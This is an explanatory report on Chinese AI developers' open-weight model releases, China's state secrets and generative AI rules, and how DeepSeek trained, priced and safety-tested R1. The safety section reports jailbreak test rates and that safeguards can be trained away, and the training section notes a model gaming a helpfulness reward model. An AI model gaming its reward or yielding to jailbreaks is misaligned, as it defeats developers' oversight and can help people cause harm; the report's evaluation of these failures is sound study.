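# Chinese AI developers between open publication and state secrecy

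## What AI developers can publish or withhold, and what the Chinese state can require

A large language model is a program trained on text to answer questions, write software and do other language tasks. Its developer can sell access to it, give it away or keep it for internal use. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, gave away R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Other leading Chinese developers have continued to release strong models for anyone to download. But the Chinese state has restricted travel by some of these developers' staff, examined their investors and drafted export controls on advanced models, so whether the releases continue depends on officials as well as companies.

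Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Six companies come up again and again in the debate over whether that will last:

- DeepSeek came out of a private hedge fund, High-Flyer, which also finances it.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, is China's leading provider of cloud computing and makes the Qwen models.
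- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one of the big internet companies that build their own models.
- Moonshot AI, a startup with money from Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, began at Tsinghua University, has state entities among its funders and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax is a startup that won clearance alongside DeepSeek in October 2026 to take its models abroad, as Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported.

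### What there is to publish

A model's weights are the billions of numbers adjusted during training until its output is good. R1 has 671 billion weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. Anyone with the weights, the accompanying code and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer for anything.

The weights reveal little about how the developer arrived at them. Outsiders have to learn that from the technical report, a paper in which the developer describes the model's design, training and performance. Competitors can use the weights as a finished model, but a well-described method also helps them train their next one. DeepSeek published its report on R1 two days after the launch. Z.ai took about a week and a half to publish its report on GLM-4.5, Alibaba two weeks for Qwen3 and Moonshot two and a half weeks for Kimi K2, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

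All four of those developers released weights, architecture and code, but hardly any developer anywhere releases its training data. Many people argue that a model without its data and training code should not be called "open source", which is why "open-weight" is the more exact term. Chinese officials still mostly say "open source". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of large developers, found companies most opaque about their training data, the computing power they used and what happens to their models after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

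Companies publish test results more freely, because good results help promote their models. But developers mostly run the tests themselves and choose which results to publish. The US government's AI testing centre found that many leading models performed differently in independent tests than their developers had reported. Developers publish fewer results on safety than on performance. DeepSeek added a 12-page safety report to a later, peer-reviewed paper on R1, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 report has a separate section on safety tests. For Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, Meinhardt and colleagues noted only detailed performance scores.

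Finally, a developer can keep the model itself secret by training it, using it internally and announcing nothing. Outsiders will then have little to go on beyond rumour and guesses about computing power. Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China "apparently shares its best with everyone". The word "apparently" is needed because a list of releases can show that Chinese companies publish strong models, but not that they publish their strongest.

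### Downloading a model and renting one

Most people who use AI reach it through a website, an app or software that sends requests through a programming interface (API), and the model runs on the provider's computers. This hosted access lets the developer log requests, refuse some of them, block a customer or replace the model overnight.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines, keep private data there, and train the model further for a special purpose. Further training can also remove the refusals that the developer built in. The main limit is cost. Webster estimated that the hardware needed to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars, so many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which may not be the developer. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa.

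The licence that comes with a model's weights sets out what a downloader may legally do. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the material with almost no conditions. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which is about as generous and also protects users against patent claims by the licensor. Moonshot modified the MIT License for Kimi K2 to require businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. Chinese licence terms had been stricter not long before. DeepSeek's V3, released a month before R1, came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, and Alibaba had restricted some versions of Qwen2.5 to research.

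A developer can tighten the licence on its next model or decide not to publish it, but it cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded. Deleting the original files does not remove those copies or the new models built from them, and the developer cannot shut them down or push a safety fix to everyone. Misuse is also harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of an international scientific report on AI safety.

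A developer can withdraw a hosted model after release, unlike a model whose weights it has published. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). DeepSeek could not switch R1 off for everyone, even if Beijing ordered it to.

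Chinese officials seem to consider the same distinction important. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said in October 2026 that the export controls then under discussion would cover transfers of the underlying technology, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs.

### Three reasons for withholding

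Developers most often withhold weights to protect revenue or a lead over competitors. This practice, commercial closing, can also extend to methods. Baidu, the Chinese search company, kept its models closed for years, and its chief executive was among the most vocal defenders of proprietary models in China. Competitive pressure from successful open models then led Baidu to release its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, but such pressure could also lead companies to close their models. Alibaba can afford to give Qwen away because some of the users go on to rent its cloud. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own, and Meinhardt and colleagues were unsure whether open release would be profitable in the long run. Webster added that the shortage of advanced chips makes it hard for Chinese startups to serve many customers while also training new models, so they lose less revenue by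 giving weights away than it might seem, because they could not have met all the demand for paid access anyway.

Safety withholding happens when a developer judges that public release could cause serious harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. A company with the same doubt about an open-weight model is in a harder position, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards. Its surest precaution is to withhold the weights.

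State-directed concealment means that a developer withholds a model, a method or the existence of a capability because a government requires it. The US government's June order to Anthropic is a partial example. The order required a licence for foreigners, but Anthropic's own technical limits meant it had to shut down access for everyone.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer withheld a model for safety, for commercial reasons or because of a state order. If the order to Anthropic had stayed confidential, customers would have seen two models disappear and could reasonably have suspected a dangerous flaw or a change of business plan. Baidu kept its models closed for years, which would have looked the same if its motive had been fear of misuse. An expected download that never appears on a developer's page could have any of the three explanations. A developer may also have more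 than one motive, since a company that sells hosted access profits from withholding its weights whether or not it believes releasing them is dangerous. Published risk tests make the safety explanation more credible, and a leaked or official order would show that the state was responsible. In China, evidence of such an order may be hard to get because officials can make the order itself a secret.

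### What the Chinese state can require

Webster had no doubt that Beijing can stop companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means". He inferred from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials had not found the risk unacceptable as of August 2026. The "other means" include informal pressure, which leaves few written records and is harder to describe than the legal means.

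The State Secrets Law, which dates from 1988, is the most sweeping of these laws. Legislators revised it for the second time in February 2024, with effect from 1 May. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter with a vital bearing on national security and interests that officials have identified by legal procedure and that only a limited number of people may know for a set time. Article 13 lists the fields, including defence, diplomacy, the economy, and science and technology, and also covers anything else the national secrecy authority decides on. The law sets three levels of classification, according to how much harm a leak would do. It obliges every enterprise and citizen to guard state secrets and puts the Communist Party in charge of the whole system.

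A powerful model becomes a state secret only if someone with the authority classifies it. But the rules favour caution. Under Article 17, in the Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), a body that thinks it has produced something beyond its own authority to classify must first protect the material and then ask a higher authority at once. Most of these duties fall on state organs and on organisations that handle state secrets. An AI company that took on weapons research would be such an organisation, and it would first need official approval for secret work.

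Such a company would have to review anything it planned to publish. It could not send classified material over the internet without approved protection, so it could not post classified weights for download. Staff in secret posts need permission to leave China, and for a period after they quit, the law restricts their travel and their choice of employer. Classification normally lasts up to 10, 20 or 30 years depending on the level, far longer than the useful life of any model so far.

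Lawyers have differed in emphasis over how much the 2024 revision changed for private business. Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, stressed that the law kept its broad definition of a secret. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* said the revision would mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to secrets, but warned multinationals that deal with them to take care. The revision also added "work secrets", which fall below the level of state secrets but would still do some damage if leaked. State bodies must protect them under separate rules. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* saw no attempt to increase the risks for companies. For AI developers, the breadth of Article 13 probably matters more than anything new in 2024, because officials could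 plainly apply its "science and technology" category to a training method.

Unlike a state secret, a trade secret is commercial information that a company keeps private because competitors would profit from it. The company may publish it whenever it likes, although the same document can also contain state secrets. DeepSeek was free to publish its training recipe for R1, but it would have lost that choice if officials had classified the recipe.

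The 2023 rules on generative AI are narrower but affect companies far more often. Seven agencies, led by the internet regulator, issued them in July 2023. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives an English text. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors may ask where the training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, so the state can know a good deal about a model that the public does not. Inspectors must keep any state or commercial secrets they learn confidential.

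The rules do not mention model weights, and a company that only posts files for researchers to download can fairly argue that it offers no public service. The regulator still has leverage over any developer that runs a chatbot in China, because it can order the service suspended. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded 48 new services in the filing system in January and February 2026.

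Article 3 commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", which leaves officials free to favor either one. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted the article among three pro-business provisions added in the final version of the rules. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, urged "open source and openness" and then asked for security and controllability. Webster saw the same double message in the speech and concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

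Several agencies share the decision. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, handles content and the filing of services. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology drew up the October 2026 draft of the export catalogue. The catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The science ministry is also responsible for promoting AI, along with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner. The NDRC said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on a dedicated AI law, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly bulletin.

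## What DeepSeek published in January 2025, and why

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that owned far more computing power than it needed for trading. Liang Wenfeng, who had studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University, founded the fund, High-Flyer, in 2015, and by 2021 it had reached about 100 billion yuan. As it grew, he bought graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. An AI company that High-Flyer set up in 2019 built a cluster of 1,100 GPUs for about 200 million yuan. A second cluster, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, followed two years later and cost 1 billion yuan. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, 于 (2023) quoted Liang as saying that pure investing would have needed only "a few cards" and that curiosity accounted for most of the rest. In May 2023 High-Flyer moved its work on large models to a separate company, DeepSeek.

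### Liang's reasons for publishing

Liang avoided publicity. Before R1 he had given only two media interviews about this work, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In the first, in May 2023, when DeepSeek had no model to release, Liang told Waves that the company could "share most of our training results publicly" and still do business. He wanted even small app makers to be able to use a large model cheaply, and he did not want a few companies to monopolise the technology. He admitted that basic research was a poor investment. Venture capitalists wanted quick products and a way to cash out, so High-Flyer would fund the research.

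By July 2024 DeepSeek had released its V2 model and started a price war among Chinese developers. In the interview that month, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the interviewer asked how a company that publishes its inventions could protect itself from imitators. Liang answered that secrecy delays competitors only briefly, since even OpenAI's closed approach had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learn by doing the work. Publishing helped keep them, he said, because engineers take pride in seeing others use their ideas. He added that open source and papers "do not cost us anything" and earn a company respect.

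Liang also argued that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from technology that others invented and should begin to contribute. The interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had moved from open to closed. Liang replied, "We will not change to closed source." He thought a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

All of this was easy for Liang to say in 2024, when DeepSeek took a small margin on its API and neither had nor sought outside investors. A better test of his conviction came in May 2026, when he spoke to investors behind closed doors for 3 hours and 44 minutes. A transcript leaked in July. In *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”*, Huxiu (2026) warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and that the text had been produced by speech-recognition software and then edited by AI. But in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 李 and 温 (2026) reported that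 institutional investors in DeepSeek had vouched for the content.

According to the transcript, Liang still called openness "our original intention", but he now also supported it with a calculation. DeepSeek sets its API price so that newly bought hardware pays for itself in ten months, which he said was roughly a sixfold profit. Other companies can download the same model and sell access to it, but their costs are higher, so they make nothing at that price. He conceded that if DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, these rivals could undercut it and openness would hurt the company. His commercial case for openness therefore depends on DeepSeek remaining the cheapest operator of its own models and on investors accepting less than the maximum return.

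Accounts differ on what Liang promised about DeepSeek's strongest models. Phoenix Finance's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reported him as saying that DeepSeek would not release a weaker version while keeping a stronger one in-house. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relied on Yicai's report of the transcript, reported only that the company was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open.

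### The release of 20 January 2025

DeepSeek released the weights of two large models, R1 and its experimental forerunner R1-Zero, along with six much smaller ones. It put the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, on the code-sharing site GitHub the same day and on a preprint server two days later. The smaller models had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, against R1's 671 billion. DeepSeek made them by distillation, which meant training existing open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to imitate about 800,000 sample answers. It had prepared these answers, most of them worked solutions, for R1's own training.

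Distillation worked surprisingly well. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the smallest distilled model solved 28.9% of the problems on an average attempt, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9.3%. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0%. The same Qwen model scored 72.6% when trained to imitate R1's answers instead. By releasing R1, DeepSeek therefore let other developers use it to train their own smaller models, as well as use R1 itself.

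DeepSeek withheld the software that trains its models. In an undated statement on its methods, it promises weights, technical reports and "inference tool code", meaning the software that runs a finished model. Guo and colleagues described the training software module by module, but a competitor would still have to write and debug the code.

DeepSeek also kept the training data private, apart from a small sample. It disclosed that R1's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books, but it did not identify the pages or books. It released neither the full set of problems used in R1's reasoning training nor the 800,000 sample answers. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the training run without first rebuilding the data and the code.

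### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Developers had usually taught models to reason by showing them step-by-step solutions written by people. Guo and colleagues suspected that this limited models, because human solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking that a hard problem requires. They trained R1-Zero without these examples. They started from V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, and used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

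The problems needed answers that a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles in the reasoning data. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to mark them automatically.

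A round of training went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 separate answers to the same question. A template told it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its final answer between another.
2. A program compared each mathematical answer with the correct one, or ran each piece of code against test cases, and gave a reward for correctness. It gave another reward, with the same weight, for following the template.
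3. The algorithm worked out how much better or worse each answer had done than the other answers to the same question.
4. It then adjusted the model's weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions and therefore 512 answers in each. Nobody marked the reasoning itself.

The comparison in step 3 gives the algorithm its name, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek researchers had published it in 2024. For each answer i in a group of n, GRPO turns the reward r into an "advantage" A:

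Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose the model gives four answers to a question, and the program scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and each score lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for the two correct answers and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for the two wrong ones. Training pushes the model towards the first and fourth answers and equally strongly away from the other two.

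If only one of the four answers is correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The correct answer now gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. A rare success on a hard question therefore changes the model more than a routine success on an easy one. When all four answers score the same, none has an advantage over the others, so the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

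An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how good each answer will be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing power. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main attraction was that it needed less hardware and was easier to run, which matters a lot to a company short of chips.

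GRPO also restrains changes to the model in two ways. It caps how much the training objective can gain from making an answer more probable in a single update, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the run.

DeepSeek chose the simple scoring rules deliberately. Many developers judge answers with a separate neural network, called a reward model, but a model in training can learn to get high scores from it without getting better at the task. DeepSeek saw this in a later experiment, where scores from a reward model for helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. A fixed check of a mathematical answer is harder to exploit, but it limits the method, since no simple rule can mark an essay. Science News' *A look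 under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* drew the same contrast between mathematics and code, which have verifiable answers, and people's reading preferences, which are subjective.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end, according to the revised paper. The January 2025 version gave the final score as 71.0%. When the model answered each problem several times and a program took the most common answer, the score reached 86.7%. The average human competitor got 37.8%. In January 2025, these results put an openly released model level with OpenAI's o1, which scored 79.2%. The competition no longer separates the best models.

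The model also wrote much longer answers as training went on, without being told to. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was rare early on and rose sharply after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues presented this as reasoning the model had developed by itself.

That reading needs some caution because DeepSeek had already trained V3-Base on a great deal of mathematics and code, and acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened habits the base model learned from such text. To check, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on a small Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary version. So the method does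 not depend on reasoning copied from o1, although the experiment cannot show how much of R1-Zero's far larger gain came from its base model.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. It switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, its text was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and following instructions. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it again in four stages.

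R1's training began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, called "cold start" data. R1-Zero produced the raw solutions, and software kept the ones that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base to imitate these examples. It acknowledged that the first-person tone of R1's reasoning came from this step and warned that the tone might lead users to trust the model more than they should.

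DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, as it had for R1-Zero, and added a reward for staying in one language. The reward was the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the intended language. It slightly lowered performance in tests, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read.

In the third stage, the improved model generated many solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, and started again from V3-Base, training it on the combined set. It also used these 800,000 samples to train the distilled models.

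The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, on all kinds of requests. Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness scored the answers that no rule could check. DeepSeek used these models only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because of the risk that R1 would learn to game them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, likewise says that the reward models became usable only once the reasoning skills were secure.

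| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | Cold-start examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | 800,000 selected examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on all tasks | 79.8 | 87.6 |

AlpacaEval compares a model's replies to everyday requests with those of a reference model. The table shows that the four stages added very little mathematical ability beyond R1-Zero's. The cold-start examples lowered the model's AIME score by 19 points, and reinforcement learning then recovered those points. The extra work gave DeepSeek a model that people would want to talk to.

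AIME 2024 problems had been on the internet for months before DeepSeek trained R1, so some may have ended up in the training data despite DeepSeek's filters. AIME 2025 took place after the training, and R1 solved 75% of its problems, compared with 80% for o1. Memorised answers therefore cannot explain most of R1's performance.

### What the cost figures cover

The low price of DeepSeek's models soon became better known than the method, and it contributed to the fall in technology shares a week after the release. People often confuse the two figures in circulation.

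The larger figure is for V3, the December 2024 model that shares its base with R1. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took about 2.79 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. A GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules.

DeepSeek published no cost for R1 itself in January 2025. The *Nature* version gave one in September, $294,000. That covered 147,000 GPU-hours, again priced at $2 each: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for preparing training examples and 41,000 for R1. DeepSeek used 512 H800s at a time, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 on R1.

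The $294,000 covers only the reasoning training, which started from the existing V3-Base model. Adding the V3 figure brings the total for the final runs to about $5.9 million, but R1 cost DeepSeek much more than that. DeepSeek says the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The R1 table omits the preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-weight model, which ran on A100 chips, and the approaches that failed. Neither figure includes salaries.

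A notional rent also doesn't show how much money a company must have before it can start. High-Flyer's second cluster alone had cost 1 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million. Outsiders have never agreed on how many chips DeepSeek had. ChinaTalk reported chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess of more than 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. Huxiu's transcript of the May 2026 talk gives the equivalent of about 20,000. If the transcript is right, Patel's guess was much too high, but even 20,000 is about forty times the number that trained R1.

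Training R1 to reason took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3, its base model. A developer with a strong base model could therefore add this kind of reasoning using a small fraction of the computing time needed to train that model. DeepSeek had also published V3's weights, so other developers could start from V3.

### What the *Nature* version added on safety

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on 17 September 2025. The paper's supplement included a new safety report, which is unusually informative about how a hosted model differs from a downloaded one because DeepSeek tested R1 both ways.

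DeepSeek adds a filter to R1 on its own website and app. Software compares each user's question with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a set of safety standards, and V3 determines whether to retract the answer. Someone who downloads the weights gets R1 without this filter. DeepSeek published the full instructions for V3's review and advised other companies to build a similar system.

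The main test had 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, on subjects from discrimination to drugs and cybercrime. DeepSeek then combined the questions with 2,232 "jailbreaks", which are instructions designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. GPT-4o graded the replies, and in a sample its grades matched human ones more than 95% of the time. The table gives the percentage of replies that it judged unsafe.

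| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

DeepSeek concluded that R1's inherent safety was "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is fair for plain questions, but under jailbreaks R1 without a filter gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek blamed the lack of a filter around locally run models, but V3 and Qwen also had no filter and did far better than R1, so something about R1 itself must also have mattered. Adding the filter made the hosted service safer, but the service then rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak questions outright.

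Guo and colleagues acknowledged in their ethics statement that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning would make such plans more workable. They added that users could remove its protections through further training. But the published tests measured only how often R1 answered harmful questions. They did not measure how much its answers would help someone who meant to act on them, which matters more when deciding whether to release weights.

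The published comparisons also came too late to inform the release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is in the table, did not exist in January 2025, and DeepSeek collected some of its benchmark results in April. DeepSeek may have run other tests before the launch, but it has not published any. It reported that R1 on its own failed 86% of the jailbreak tests eight months after people began downloading the model.

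### How much others could reproduce

Other researchers started copying the method within days. The *Nature* version cites three early efforts, including TinyZero and Open-R1. In TinyZero, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a small model on a number puzzle for less than $30 and saw it begin to check its own work. Open-R1 was a project at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had withheld. By May 2025 the Open-R1 team had published 350,000 reasoning examples generated with R1 and a small model that roughly matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

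Matching DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a larger model proved harder. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu and colleagues, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, applied GRPO to the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had used for its direct experiment. It scored 30% on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had reported 47%. They suspected that the R1 paper had omitted critical details. After making several changes to the algorithm, they reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and they published their code and data.

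The January paper gave competitors the idea and evidence that it worked, but they still had a good deal of engineering to do. This roughly matched what Liang told Waves in 2024, that technology has no secrets but replication takes time and money. ByteDance needed about two months to pass DeepSeek's result on the smaller model. None of the experiments at ByteDance, Berkeley and Hugging Face repeated the training of the full 671-billion-weight R1.

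DeepSeek also described what had failed, which saved its competitors some time. It had tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. It had tried the kind of tree search used by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, but found that text has far too many possible continuations. Reinforcement learning on its own smaller base models, of 7 and 16 billion weights, had brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Companies seldom publish such failures, which take as much computing power to discover as successes do.

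The later *Nature* supplement gives the learning rates, the number of answers per question, the length limits, the size of each data set and several of the prompts, most of which the January text lacked. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, thought the evidence was by then "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance, as Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. He added that researchers were already extending R1's methods beyond mathematics and code. DeepSeek still had not released the full training data or the training code, but by September 2025 other groups had published substitutes for both.

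## How markets and governments responded in early 2025

American investors reacted to R1 a week after its release. On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train large models, fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss by any American company, according to The Edge Singapore. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* gave a slightly higher figure. The previous record was also Nvidia's, a loss of $279 billion in September 2024. The S&P 500 index fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq, which includes more technology companies, fell 3.1%. In total, American shares lost more than $1 trillion, Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune.

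By that Monday DeepSeek's chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). The app's success probably alarmed investors more than anything in DeepSeek's papers, because the widely quoted cost figure for V3, about $5.6 million, had been public for a month. Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and should have attracted notice in December. He suspected that R1 drew much more attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, while OpenAI's o1 showed them only the answer.

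### Why investors sold Nvidia

American technology companies were spending billions of dollars on data centres because they believed the best models needed enormous numbers of chips. DeepSeek seemed to have nearly matched those models for a few million dollars. Investors reasoned that if other developers could do the same, the big companies would buy fewer chips and Nvidia's sales would grow more slowly.

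One weakness in this reasoning was that the cost figure covered only the final training run. Amodei added that even if the figure was right, it was roughly what the industry should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold each year, so matching a year-old American model should have cost about a quarter as much as the original. V3 was weaker than those models, which Amodei counted as another factor of two, so about an eighth of the original cost would have been normal. If an American company had spent $40 million on its model, an eighth would be $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported. Amodei said only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's".

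Amodei also rejected the idea that cheaper training meant companies would need fewer chips, and he called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". In his example, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. A discovery that doubles efficiency cuts those costs to $5 million and $50 million. A company with $100 million could save the difference, but Amodei expected it to spend the full amount on a model that solves more than 60%, because better models are worth so much.

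Nvidia responded by praising DeepSeek. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), from Investing.com, quoted Nvidia as calling R1 "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling". The term means getting better answers by letting a model do more computing on each question, as R1 does when it reasons at length. A popular reasoning model can therefore keep many chips busy after its training ends.

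Spending on AI went up. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend 77% more in 2026. These sums include buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and they are not evidence that cheaper training caused any of the increase. But investors who sold Nvidia shares because they expected its largest customers to cut spending were wrong.

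### Trump's "wake-up call"

President Trump spoke about DeepSeek that same evening at a dinner for House Republicans at his golf resort in Miami. News reports led with his remark that its release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", but the full transcript in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025) is more optimistic. Trump called the news "a positive" four times, saying American companies would copy the method and get the same result for less money. He also warned that nobody knew whether DeepSeek's claims were true.

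In the speech, Trump mentioned his order of the previous week revoking President Biden's AI regulations and promised tariffs on foreign chips, which he had already planned. He announced no new measure against DeepSeek. Meyer thought DeepSeek had caught the administration by surprise, days after Trump announced a privately funded $500 billion programme of AI data centres.

### The argument over chip controls

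The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. People on both sides of the debate over those controls soon cited R1 as evidence.

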